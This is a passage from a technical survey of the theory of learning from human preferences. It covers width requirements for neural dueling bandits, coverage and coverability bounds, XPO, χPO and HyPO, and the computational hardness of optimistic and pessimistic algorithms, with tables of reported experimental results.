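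For T = 1,000, that is a width of 10⁴², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A layer connecting two sets of 10⁴² units has 10⁸⁴ weights, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Including the factor (log m)³ would multiply the required width by about a million.

Part of this requirement comes from a loose exponent. The error grows like √m · s^(4/3), where s, the distance from θ₀, is of order √(t/m). The power of t should therefore be 2/3, but the paper writes 4/3. Using 2/3 throughout the proof reduces the requirement to T¹⁰, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 comparisons.

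*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces it further to T⁶, or 10¹⁸. The method still trains every layer of the network, but it computes uncertainty only from the features entering the last layer, which also makes the matrix V much smaller.

The main difficulty in Oh and colleagues' proof is showing that the last layer's weights stay bounded. With numerical rewards, least squares gives a formula for these weights that bounds their length directly, but logistic regression has no such formula. They start with a loose bound that grows like √t, combine it with the large width to derive a constant bound, and then use the constant bound in the analysis. They note that the required width would fall to T³, as for similar methods with numerical rewards, if they could prove the constant bound without extra assumptions.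 Even T³ would mean a width of a billion for 1,000 comparisons.

Their regret bound is of order

√(dT) + d · √(Σₜ vₜ) + T · d³ · m^(−1/6) · E^(4/3),

where d is both the input dimension and the number of last-layer features, vₜ is the variance of the t-th answer, and E measures how far the network's outputs are from the true rewards. The last term shows where T⁶ comes from, because at m = T⁶ the factor T · m^(−1/6) equals 1. The term is then of order d³, which is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 4,096 features. With E and the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is therefore vacuous until T reaches tens of billions, even at the required width.

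The algorithm is variance-aware because it gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome is hard to predict. The outcome of a comparison that one side wins with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the sides are evenly matched and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. In principle, the second term of the bound can be far smaller than d√T if most comparisons are lopsided.

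Under the theorem's assumptions, however, the Bradley–Terry model leaves little room for improvement. Rewards between −1 and 1 keep p between 12% and 88%, so the variance is between 0.105 and 0.25, and the second term is between 0.32 · d√T and 0.5 · d√T. Weighting also isn't needed for precision in this model. With fixed features and a correct model, ordinary maximum likelihood already accounts for how informative each comparison is, which makes it the most precise estimator in large samples.

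### Experiments with ordinary widths

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on two synthetic rewards, 10(x · θ)² and cos(3x · θ), where θ here is a fixed random vector. Inputs had five features, each round had five options, and the networks had two hidden layers of width 50. Over 20 repetitions, both algorithms had lower regret than three methods that assume a linear reward. Regret increased with more features or more options.

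Both test rewards are unchanged when x becomes −x, so on inputs drawn symmetrically around zero, the best linear fit is flat. The comparison shows that a nonlinear model helps with these rewards, but it doesn't test the neural method against other nonlinear ones, such as a linear model on the 15 products of pairs of features, which could represent the squared reward exactly.

The experiments also depart from the theory. With the constants set to 1, a width of 50 satisfies m ≥ T¹⁴ only for T = 1. The squared reward averages about 5.6, outside the assumed range of −1 to 1. Verma and colleagues set ν to 1 instead of computing it, penalize the size of the weights instead of their distance from θ₀, and recompute the gradient features from the trained weights each round. The last change matters most because the proof relies on fixed features.

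Oh and colleagues used width 100 in their main experiments, and their methods had lower regret than both NDB algorithms and the linear baselines on three synthetic rewards. In longer runs of 10,000 rounds with widths of 500 and 1,000, average regret per round kept falling. They also tested the weighting on a real dataset, UCI Statlog, with noise-free preferences. After 200 rounds, one of their methods had a regret of 0.017 with weighting and 0.199 without it. Noise-free preferences are the most favorable case for weighting, and the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards can't produce them.

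These results suggest that the algorithms work at ordinary widths, but the theorems don't explain why. With d = 5, m = 100, and E and the constants set to 1, the last term in Oh and colleagues' bound is about 58T, far above the trivial bound of 2T.

### A well-conditioned kernel and a small effective dimension

The proofs require every eigenvalue of H to be at least some positive number λ₀. If two inputs are identical, H has a zero eigenvalue and the assumption fails. If they are nearly identical, as two drafts of the same answer might be, λ₀ must be close to zero. One of the width conditions then requires a very wide network, because the minimum width grows like 1/λ₀⁴.

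But a large λ₀ makes the effective dimension large. Within each round, the differences among K options span up to K − 1 directions, and a bound on the eigenvalues of H keeps all of these directions separate across rounds. In the notation above, this gives

d̃ ≥ T(K − 1) · log(1 + Kλ₀/(λκ)).

With T = 1,000, K = 5, λκ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, d̃ is at least 1,600, while √T is about 32. To get d̃ below 32, λ₀ must be less than about 0.0016. A stronger penalty λ also reduces d̃, but it increases the term B√(λκ) in the regret bound.

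*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off can make the regret bounds of NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling useless. These earlier algorithms learn from numerical rewards and have bounds of the form d̃√T. If the vector of true rewards has a substantial component along every eigenvector of H, the NeuralUCB bound grows at least linearly in T for every choice of λ, because each eigenvector adds to d̃ if its eigenvalue is large and to B if it is small. The paper proves a similar result for Neural Thompson Sampling.

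This applies to the bounds, not to the regret the algorithms incur in practice. A reward with a large component along every eigenvector resembles noise with respect to the kernel. If the eigenvalues shrink quickly and the reward depends mostly on the leading eigenvectors, both d̃ and B can stay small. Deb and colleagues cite earlier work in which d̃ grows only logarithmically when the eigenvalues decay polynomially.

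For some problems, regret proportional to T is unavoidable. Suppose each round offers two new options whose inputs are perpendicular to all previous ones, and a coin flip made in advance gives one of them reward 1 and the other reward 0. The learner can't infer anything about the new options from earlier rounds, so every learner has expected regret T/2. The kernel matrix can still be well conditioned in this example.

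This example also contradicts a bound that Deb and colleagues state for NeuSquareCB, their algorithm that applies SquareCB exploration to neural networks. The bound is of order √(KT), doesn't depend on the effective dimension, and assumes nothing about the reward except its range. The error is probably in the claim that a small random perturbation of the network's output gives the loss a unique minimum while keeping it steeply curved. In most directions, the perturbation adds curvature of only order 1/√m, so the constant in the regret bound would have to grow with the width. We therefore can't use this result to avoid the effective dimension.

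### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

Reward models start from pretrained rather than random weights, and usually need only a small change to those weights to learn a new task. This makes a linear approximation around the pretrained weights more plausible. The approximation would also be more expressive than a linear head on a frozen backbone, because its features include gradients with respect to the weights of every trained layer.

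Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They proved that fine-tuning can behave like a kernel method under certain conditions, such as phrasing the task as a meaningful prompt. Their experiments showed that it doesn't always do so, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) reports that Sun and Raskutti extended the theory to pretrained starting weights for fully connected networks in 2025.

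Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested whether penalizing distance from the pretrained weights keeps fine-tuning close to linear. They trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model, to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a review is positive (SST-2). They compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its linear approximation.

| Penalty | Gap from linear model, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Gap from linear model, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
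|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the network closer to its linear approximation, but even the strongest one closes less than 40% of the gap and lowers accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On SST-2, a weak penalty made the gap larger. The paper's theoretical upper bound on the gap also grows with training time, whatever the penalty.

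In the same experiments, the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue) of a kernel matrix for just 32 CoLA examples was as high as 11,618, even after adding 0.0001 to both eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. It therefore seems unrealistic to expect more than a tiny λ₀ for thousands of texts, though eigenvalues that shrink quickly also keep the effective dimension small.

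These are classification tasks with small adapters on a small model. Full fine-tuning of a large reward model could be closer to linear or further from it. In either case, approximate linearity is not enough for the regret proofs, which need the approximation error to remain negligible after summing over every comparison.

### Choosing responses for people to compare

The algorithms can still be useful for collecting preference data, where a developer can generate many responses to a prompt but ask about only two. Verma and colleagues tested this with 50 ChatGPT responses to each prompt. A frozen text encoder, Sentence-BERT, turned each prompt and response into a vector, and a small network learned the reward from these vectors. This avoids computing gradients through a large language model.

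Simulated preferences came from a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. NDB-UCB chose responses with a higher average reward than NDB-TS, linear versions of both algorithms, and random choice did.

A high score here means that the algorithm quickly learned to show good responses, but it doesn't measure how accurate the learned reward is on other responses. The two goals can conflict because once the algorithm is confident about the best response, its two choices become similar or identical, and comparing them provides little information. Verma and colleagues left testing whether training on the selected comparisons produces a better language model to future work.

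## Guarantees based on what the policy covers

Eluder and kernel bounds depend on the complexity of the reward class, and neural networks can express far too many reward functions for these bounds to be useful. Training starts from a pretrained language model, however, which gives nearly all of its probability to a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other bounds therefore focus on the policies, and depend on how much more likely a response is under a policy than under the data distribution.

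### Coverage coefficients

Suppose a reference policy π_ref, usually the pretrained or base model, generated the responses that people compared. The coverage coefficient of another policy π is

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical. If the reward model's training data came from π_ref, it is also the square of the coefficient C_χ that Tang and colleagues use.

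In Lee and colleagues' formulation, C(π) for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt is the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(that response). If the target policy almost always gives a response that has probability 10⁻⁶ under the base model, the coefficient is close to a million, and we would need about a million draws from the base model to see that response once. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the target policy's response has probability 10⁻⁹ under the base model for one prompt in a thousand, those prompts alone add a million to the coefficient.

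The coefficient depends on exact wording, so it can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose a correct answer has a huge number of phrasings, which together make up 1% of the base model's responses. A policy that always uses one particular phrasing may have an astronomical coefficient, but a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, has a coefficient of 100. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the base model by the average of 1/p, where p is its total probability of giving any optimal response. If this average is 100, drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest true reward gives an optimal response at least 90% of the time.

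### Coverability in place of eluder dimension

An online learner has no fixed data distribution. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the best worst-case ratio that any data distribution μ could achieve for a whole class of policies Π. For a single prompt,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y).

The best μ assigns each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π assigns it, so C_cov is the sum of those highest probabilities over all responses. A class of ten policies has a coverability of at most 10, however many possible responses there are. If each of 1,000 policies always gives a different response, the coverability is 1,000. With many prompts, we average this sum over prompts.

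The learner doesn't need μ, which appears only in the proof. A response y counts as "new" until the probabilities that the policies of past rounds give it add up to C_cov · μ(y). Each policy gives y a probability of at most C_cov · μ(y), so the probabilities y receives while it is new add up to at most 2C_cov · μ(y). Summing this bound over all responses shows that the policies place a total probability of at most 2C_cov on new responses, over any number of rounds. This limits the loss from new responses even if the learner is completely wrong about them.

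Past policies have already produced the remaining responses often enough for past accuracy to carry over. If the squared errors of each round's estimate add up to at most ζ on past policies' responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total error over T rounds by order

√(C_cov · ζ · T · log T).

This is the change of measure, with C_cov replacing the eluder dimension. The eluder argument requires ruling out any pair of functions that agree on past inputs but disagree on the next one, whereas this argument only requires that a policy can't keep producing responses that earlier policies almost never produced.

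The eluder dimension can be far larger than the coverability. The packing of ReLU units in 20 dimensions gave an eluder dimension of at least 43 billion, but none of those rewards exceeds 0.025. If a KL penalty with weight 0.05 determines the policy, such a reward can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, so the coverability of the resulting policies is below 1.7. The learner may never find the rewarding region, but it would gain little from doing so under that penalty.

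In ordinary reinforcement learning with H steps, Xie and colleagues prove regret of order H√(C_cov · T · log|F|), up to logarithmic factors, where F is the class of candidate value functions. In a video game with countless possible images but few underlying states, C_cov grows only with the number of underlying states. They also show that a weaker condition, in which some distribution covers just one good policy, is not enough for efficient exploration.

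### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, apply coverability to language models. Their algorithm, XPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy π under a KL penalty, whose weight is now β instead of τ, gives

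r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + V(x),

where V(x) depends only on the prompt. V(x) cancels in comparisons, so every policy acts as an implicit reward model. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and picks the policy that maximizes

L(π) = Σᵢ log σ( β log[π(yᵢ⁺)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻)] ).

Online DPO repeats this fit on new comparisons between responses from the current policy. It can take a very long time to find a good response that the base model rarely gives. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, even though the coverability is at most 2.

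XPO explores deliberately. Each round has the following steps:

1. For a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Ask which of the two is better, and add the comparison to the data.
3. Choose the next policy by maximizing L(π) − α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ), where the sum covers all reference responses so far.

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives, as far as the comparisons allow. It also makes the learner optimistic. For the best policy, V(x) equals r(x, y) minus β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) at every response y, so if the data determine the rewards of the reference responses, lowering their probabilities raises V(x), the value implied by the policy.

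Assume that Π contains the best KL-penalized policy, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β for every policy and response. With a suitable α, the best policy found in T rounds has a shortfall, penalty included, of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. About C_cov · log|Π|/ε² comparisons are therefore enough for a shortfall of ε, if we ignore the reward factors and logarithms.

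The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The first is the average of β log π − β log π⋆ over reference responses, where π⋆ is the best policy. XPO's extra term keeps this part small. The second is the implicit reward's error on a pair of responses, one from the current policy and one from the reference. Maximum likelihood controls the squared error on past pairs of this kind, and the change of measure extends this control to the current policy. Both parts are zero at π⋆, so they must also be small for the policy XPO selects, up to sampling error.

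Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each using a large batch of comparisons labeled by a preference model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| Iterative DPO, four times as many responses | 31.7% | 23.1% | 78.6% |

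XPO beat DPO with the same amount of data on all three benchmarks. However, its gains on the two chat benchmarks were only about 2 points, and win rates there can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, according to the paper.

### The theorem's factors for a transformer

The term log|Π| makes the bound depend on the parameter count again. If training can change nine billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 10¹¹. Even with a coverability of 2 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹³ comparisons. Rank-16 adapters with 8.4 million weights reduce this to about 19 billion, and a policy with 4,096 trained weights reduces it to about 9 million. These figures omit the reward factors, which multiply each of them by more than 200 when V_max = R_max = 1.

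The coverability coefficient, C_cov, may also be large. The assumption on density ratios implies only that C_cov is at most about e^(V_max/β), which is about 490 million for V_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The other general upper bound, the number of possible responses, is far larger. Xie and colleagues expect C_cov to be much smaller in practice because the policies in a restricted class resemble one another.

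Coverability may well be large for the class of all weight settings. Suppose the transformer can raise the probability of any one response to the allowed limit while barely changing the rest, and the base model spreads its probability thinly over many long responses. Coverability, which sums the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, is then close to e^(V_max/β). It takes the base model into account, but it can still be huge because it counts policies that training would never visit.

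### What a KL penalty costs in reward

A strong KL penalty keeps the ratios small, but it also prevents the policy from using rare responses. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a base probability of 10⁻⁶, and all others have reward 0. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the good response's odds under the base model by e^(1/β).

| Penalty weight β | Limit on the probability ratio, e^(1/β) | Average reward achieved |
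|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.000007 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 0.998 |

The policy can't get most of the reward until the limit allows a ratio close to a million. For any reward, the best penalized policy loses at most β times the target policy's KL divergence from the base, which is 13.8β here. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 this way, β has to be about 0.007, which makes the limit on the ratio about 10⁶⁰.

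A KL penalty also does not guarantee that a policy keeps the good responses it started with. Huang and colleagues analyze REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that follows the gradient of average reward. In their example, the base model initially needs at most 6 draws on average to produce an optimal response. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the optimal response becomes exponentially small, which also slows learning. This happens even with exact gradients, whatever the weight on the KL penalty. Periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy avoids the problem in their analysis, because each stage can then use a strong penalty.

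### Chi-squared regularization

With a fixed dataset, the main danger is that the policy moves to responses where the learned reward is wrong. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence is too weak a penalty to prevent this. They instead use the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2.

Their proof shows why this penalty fits. Let ε be the typical error of the learned reward differences on the comparison data. As in the bound of Tang and colleagues, the average error under a new policy π is at most about √C(π) · ε. For any β,

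√C(π) · ε ≤ β · C(π) + ε²/(4β).

Subtracting β · C(π) from the objective cancels the part of the error that grows with coverage. This leaves ε²/(4β), plus about β · C(π_target) + √C(π_target) · ε from the penalty on the target policy and the error in evaluating it. Setting β near ε/√C(π_target) makes the total of order √C(π_target) · ε, which doesn't depend on the coverage of the policy that the algorithm returns. A KL penalty can't remove this dependence, because the KL divergence may be as small as the logarithm of the probability ratio.

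The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one function in DPO. Where DPO uses log z for the probability ratio z, χPO uses z + log z. The optimal policy's ratio then stays below about 1 + R_max/β instead of e^(R_max/β). For β = 0.05 and R_max = 1, that is 21 instead of 490 million. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the theorem gives

J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C(π_target) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

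FREEHAND has the same kind of guarantee, but it needs a max–min search, while χPO needs only a single fit. Huang and colleagues note that the best β for χPO depends on the target policy's coverage, which the user doesn't know. If β is chosen without knowing this coverage, the bound grows with C(π_target) instead of its square root.

A four-response example shows how DPO can fail. The base model gives response A, with reward ½, half the time. It gives B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D the rest of the time. One of B and C has reward 1, while the other and D have reward 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of the n comparisons, in which case the fitted reward may favor the wrong one of the two. If it does, then with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO puts 69% of its probability on that response, while χPO puts about 0.05% there and almost everything on A. DPO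 would do much better here with β near 0.11, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem where no β works.

They tested both algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
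| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more robust to a weak penalty and to long training, which fits the theory. But the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty than DPO, and when we compare each method at its best setting, the difference is within the noise.

For a transformer, the main obstacle in the χPO bound is now the size of the policy class rather than coverage. If the target policy keeps the best of 16 responses from the base model, C(π_target) is only about 8. But log|Π| is 10¹¹, which makes the bound vacuous for any existing preference dataset.

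### How online samples help

DPO measures its implicit KL penalty only on responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that probability can therefore shift to responses outside it. Suppose the reference policy produces only responses 1 and 2, and the fit makes both implicit rewards too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), so 9.5% of the probability goes to response 3, which is not in the data. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, although the fit is nearly perfect on the data.

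Real language models give every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but the leak can still occur. Song and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for DPO only under global coverage, where no policy's probability ratio relative to the reference exceeds a constant C_glo. This amounts to requiring the reference to give every possible text a probability of at least 1/C_glo, which is infeasible for long responses.

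Two-stage RLHF draws responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize its measured KL divergence from the reference policy, with weight β. If the learned reward stays between −R′ and R′, this divergence is at most 2R′/β, so the reference only has to cover policies within that distance. The shortfall is then of order C_local · √ε_reward, where C_local is the largest ratio of those policies' response probabilities to the reference's, and ε_reward is the mean squared reward error on the reference's responses. The paper that proves this bound calls it "never vacuous" because C_local is finite. The bound can still be too large to be useful, since the paper also shows that a bounded KL divergence allows exponentially large ratios.

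Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, achieves this benefit without new human labels by adding to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled responses. On the same summarization task, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, and it reduced the KL divergence for both.

### Limits with outcome feedback and cyclic preferences

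People usually judge a whole response rather than each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that coverability is still enough when the learner sees only the total reward. With H steps and classes described by d parameters, the learner needs about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes. The bound for learning from comparisons has the same form, with constants that depend on the preference model.

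The algorithm fits the reward and the value function together. A learner that fits the reward first and then explores optimistically with that fit can get stuck collecting uninformative data, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Standard RLHF also fits the reward first, but it usually doesn't explore optimistically, so this worst case doesn't apply to it directly.

Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems that a learner can solve in about d²/ε² episodes if it sees a reward after each step. If it sees only the total reward, the same problems are as hard as finding the active region of a single ReLU unit, and every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d. Their upper bound still applies to these problems, so coverability must be exponential in d as well.

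The per-step version of coverability has no advantage for language models, because each state contains the whole text so far. Covering the last step is therefore as hard as covering the complete response.

Cyclic preferences cause a different failure. Huang and colleagues show that when no reward function explains the preferences, good coverage of the best policy is not enough. They give two preference functions that a learner cannot distinguish with any amount of data, and every algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 under one of them. To know that a policy is unbeaten, the learner also needs comparisons with competing policies, which the data may not contain.

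### Estimating coverage for real models

Most of these papers assume coverage without measuring it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* acknowledges that its strict coverage assumption often fails in practice.

Published KL divergences give a lower bound on C(π), which is at least e^KL by Jensen's inequality. In the summarization experiments of Song and colleagues, the trained policies had KL divergences between 27 and 69, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. The lower bounds on their coverage coefficients therefore range from 6 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10²⁹. Even with a typical reward error of 0.001, the change-of-measure bound on the average error would be at least 750, for rewards between 0 and 1. Yet these policies won 42% to 50% of their comparisons, so much of the shift in probability was probably harmless, such as changes in wording.

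A measure that ignores how extreme the largest ratios are may be more useful. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) defines the coverage profile as the share of responses from a target distribution that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. In a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile after training did not depend on length. For large N, the profile was also a better predictor than KL divergence of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. Exponential growth with length is therefore avoidable under some definitions of coverage. But Chen and colleagues note that the profile can't be estimated in general, because the target probabilities are unknown unless the target is itself a model.

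Practitioners instead report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this share "coverage" and compares training methods for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. Average coverage on four mathematics benchmarks was 16.7% after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 25.7% with the paper's variant. Shuffling the variant's adjustments among responses still gave 21.9%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on which responses received them.

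*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports similar figures for simulated household tasks. The base model succeeded in 11.5% of single attempts and solved 56.2% of tasks within 64 attempts. After training with random rewards, it solved 87.2% within 64 attempts, so pass@k can rise substantially even when the reward contains no information about the task.

Pass@k is also least informative about the tasks that matter most for the coverage coefficient. If a model fails all 64 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 5%, so it needs at least 20 or so attempts on average. It might need a hundred or a billion, and the coefficient averages these numbers across tasks. Human preferences add a further obstacle, because no automatic check can identify the best response.

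## The computation these algorithms require

The bounds so far count comparisons but not computation, so an algorithm can search every reward in a confidence set, or compare every policy with every other, without adding to its regret. For neural networks, some of these searches have no known efficient algorithm, and others are provably hard in general.

### PbOP and FREEHAND step by step

Chen and colleagues' optimistic algorithm, PbOP, and Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, FREEHAND, both start by fitting a function to past comparisons. Their later steps require much more than ordinary training. In the table, "NP-hard" means that a fast method that works in every case would also solve thousands of well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

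| Step | Computation | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| PbOP: fit preferences | Least squares | Ordinary training |
| PbOP: fit transitions | Least squares, with targets from a search over plausible models | No efficient method known |
| PbOP: compute a bonus | Find the two functions in the confidence set that disagree most about a pair | No efficient method known |
| PbOP: choose two policies | Search all history-dependent policies that no other policy clearly beats | NP-hard in general |
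| FREEHAND: fit the reward | Maximum likelihood | Ordinary training |
| FREEHAND: form the confidence set | Compare a reward's likelihood with the maximum | Easy for one reward, but there are too many to list |
| FREEHAND: choose a policy | Maximize the worst case over the set | NP-hard in general |

To check whether a given network belongs to a confidence set, we only need to run it on past comparisons. To compute PbOP's bonus, we need to find two networks that stay close to the fit on all past pairs but differ as much as possible on a new pair. Gradient descent may find two that differ somewhat, but their difference gives only a lower bound on the bonus. If the bonus is too small, PbOP may discard the best policy.

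The policy search is just as demanding. Consider a task with two states, two actions, ten steps and a fixed starting state. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and step specifies 19 actions, so there are 2^19 (about 520,000) such policies. A deterministic policy that depends on the full history specifies an action for each of 349,525 possible histories, which gives more than 10^105,000 policies.

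When the reward is a sum over steps, dynamic programming avoids listing every policy. It finds the best action in each state at the last step and works backwards. This method fails when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because the best last action may depend on everything that came before. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) say it is unclear how to plan efficiently for such rewards even in small environments.

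A general method is unlikely to exist, as a simple example shows. In a task with H yes-or-no actions, the reward can be 1 if the actions satisfy a given logical formula with H variables and 0 otherwise. A small ReLU network can compute this reward. Finding the best policy then determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. This holds even if the confidence set contains only the true reward, so the last step of both algorithms is hard in the worst case.

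Language generation removes some of these obstacles, because the state is the text so far, which already contains the history, and the transitions are known. But the algorithm must still search for the best response. The theory behind OPRIDE (Yang et al., 2026) still relies on searches like PbOP's.

### Which oracles resemble real training

Fitting a neural network exactly is hard in the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Since training often works well anyway, theorists treat some optimization routines as oracles. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step.

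The relevance of these results to practice depends on the oracle they assume. Regression and maximum likelihood resemble reward-model training, and policy optimization for one fixed reward resembles PPO. Maximizing over a confidence set and drawing a network exactly from a posterior distribution have no counterpart in standard training.

Some algorithms also need an oracle that finds the two policies whose average features differ most, relative to how well past data cover that difference. Wu and Sun point out that dynamic programming can't find this pair. The objective squares a difference between totals, so it doesn't split into a separate term for each step.

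### Adding noise to the reward

Wu and Sun avoid searching a confidence set by adding random noise to a single fitted reward. Their first algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that both the rewards and the transitions are linear in known features of the state and action. Each round has the following steps:

1. Fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have tested less.
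3. Plan for the noisy reward with dynamic programming, and add noise to the estimates of later rewards as well.
4. Run the new policy and the previous round's policy. Ask for a comparison only if randomly drawn reward weights disagree enough about the two trajectories.

Dynamic programming needs a reward for each step, but an optimistic bonus for a whole trajectory can't be divided among its steps. Adding noise to the weight vector instead of using a bonus keeps a reward for each step, so dynamic programming still works. The noise makes the planned value optimistic often enough to prove the regret bound.

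Under the Bradley–Terry model with finitely many actions, PR-LSVI runs in polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe it as the first preference-based algorithm to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The threshold for asking questions controls a trade-off in which regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of questions as T^(2b), for b up to 1/2. For a million rounds, ignoring other factors, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 and a million questions, while b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 and 1,000 questions. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on T.

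The bound also has a term of order d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · γ³, where γ is at least √κ. With ten features, ten steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, this term is about 3 × 10^20. Total regret for the two policies can't exceed 20T, so the bound is vacuous until T is above 10^19, even with the hidden factors set to 1.

For nonlinear classes, Wu and Sun propose PbTS, which draws a reward and a transition model from their posterior distributions and plans as if both were correct. The theorem bounds only regret averaged over a prior distribution, not worst-case regret, and the algorithm needs an oracle to compute the posterior. Earlier work replaces that oracle with networks trained on resampled data, but the theorem doesn't cover this substitution.

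The PbTS bound also uses a version of the eluder dimension that sums absolute rather than squared disagreements. This version is never larger than the squared one, but it is still exponential for the packed ReLU units because they agree exactly on all earlier points.

### Online regression

In one-step problems, an online regression oracle can replace the confidence set. The oracle predicts the outcome of each comparison and then updates on the result, much like a reward model in continual training. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, use the predictions to choose how often to try each action. Their algorithm has the optimal regret rate and runs in polynomial time apart from the oracle calls. Sekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*,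 add a rule for when to request a comparison.

These methods require a short list of actions because the learner must evaluate every action and spread its exploration among them. This is feasible for ten candidate responses but not for all possible texts.

### Optimism and pessimism in a single loss

Another approach builds optimism or pessimism into the training loss. For a reward r, let J⋆(r) be the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, choose the reward that maximizes

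L(r) + α · J⋆(r) online, or L(r) − α · J⋆(r) offline.

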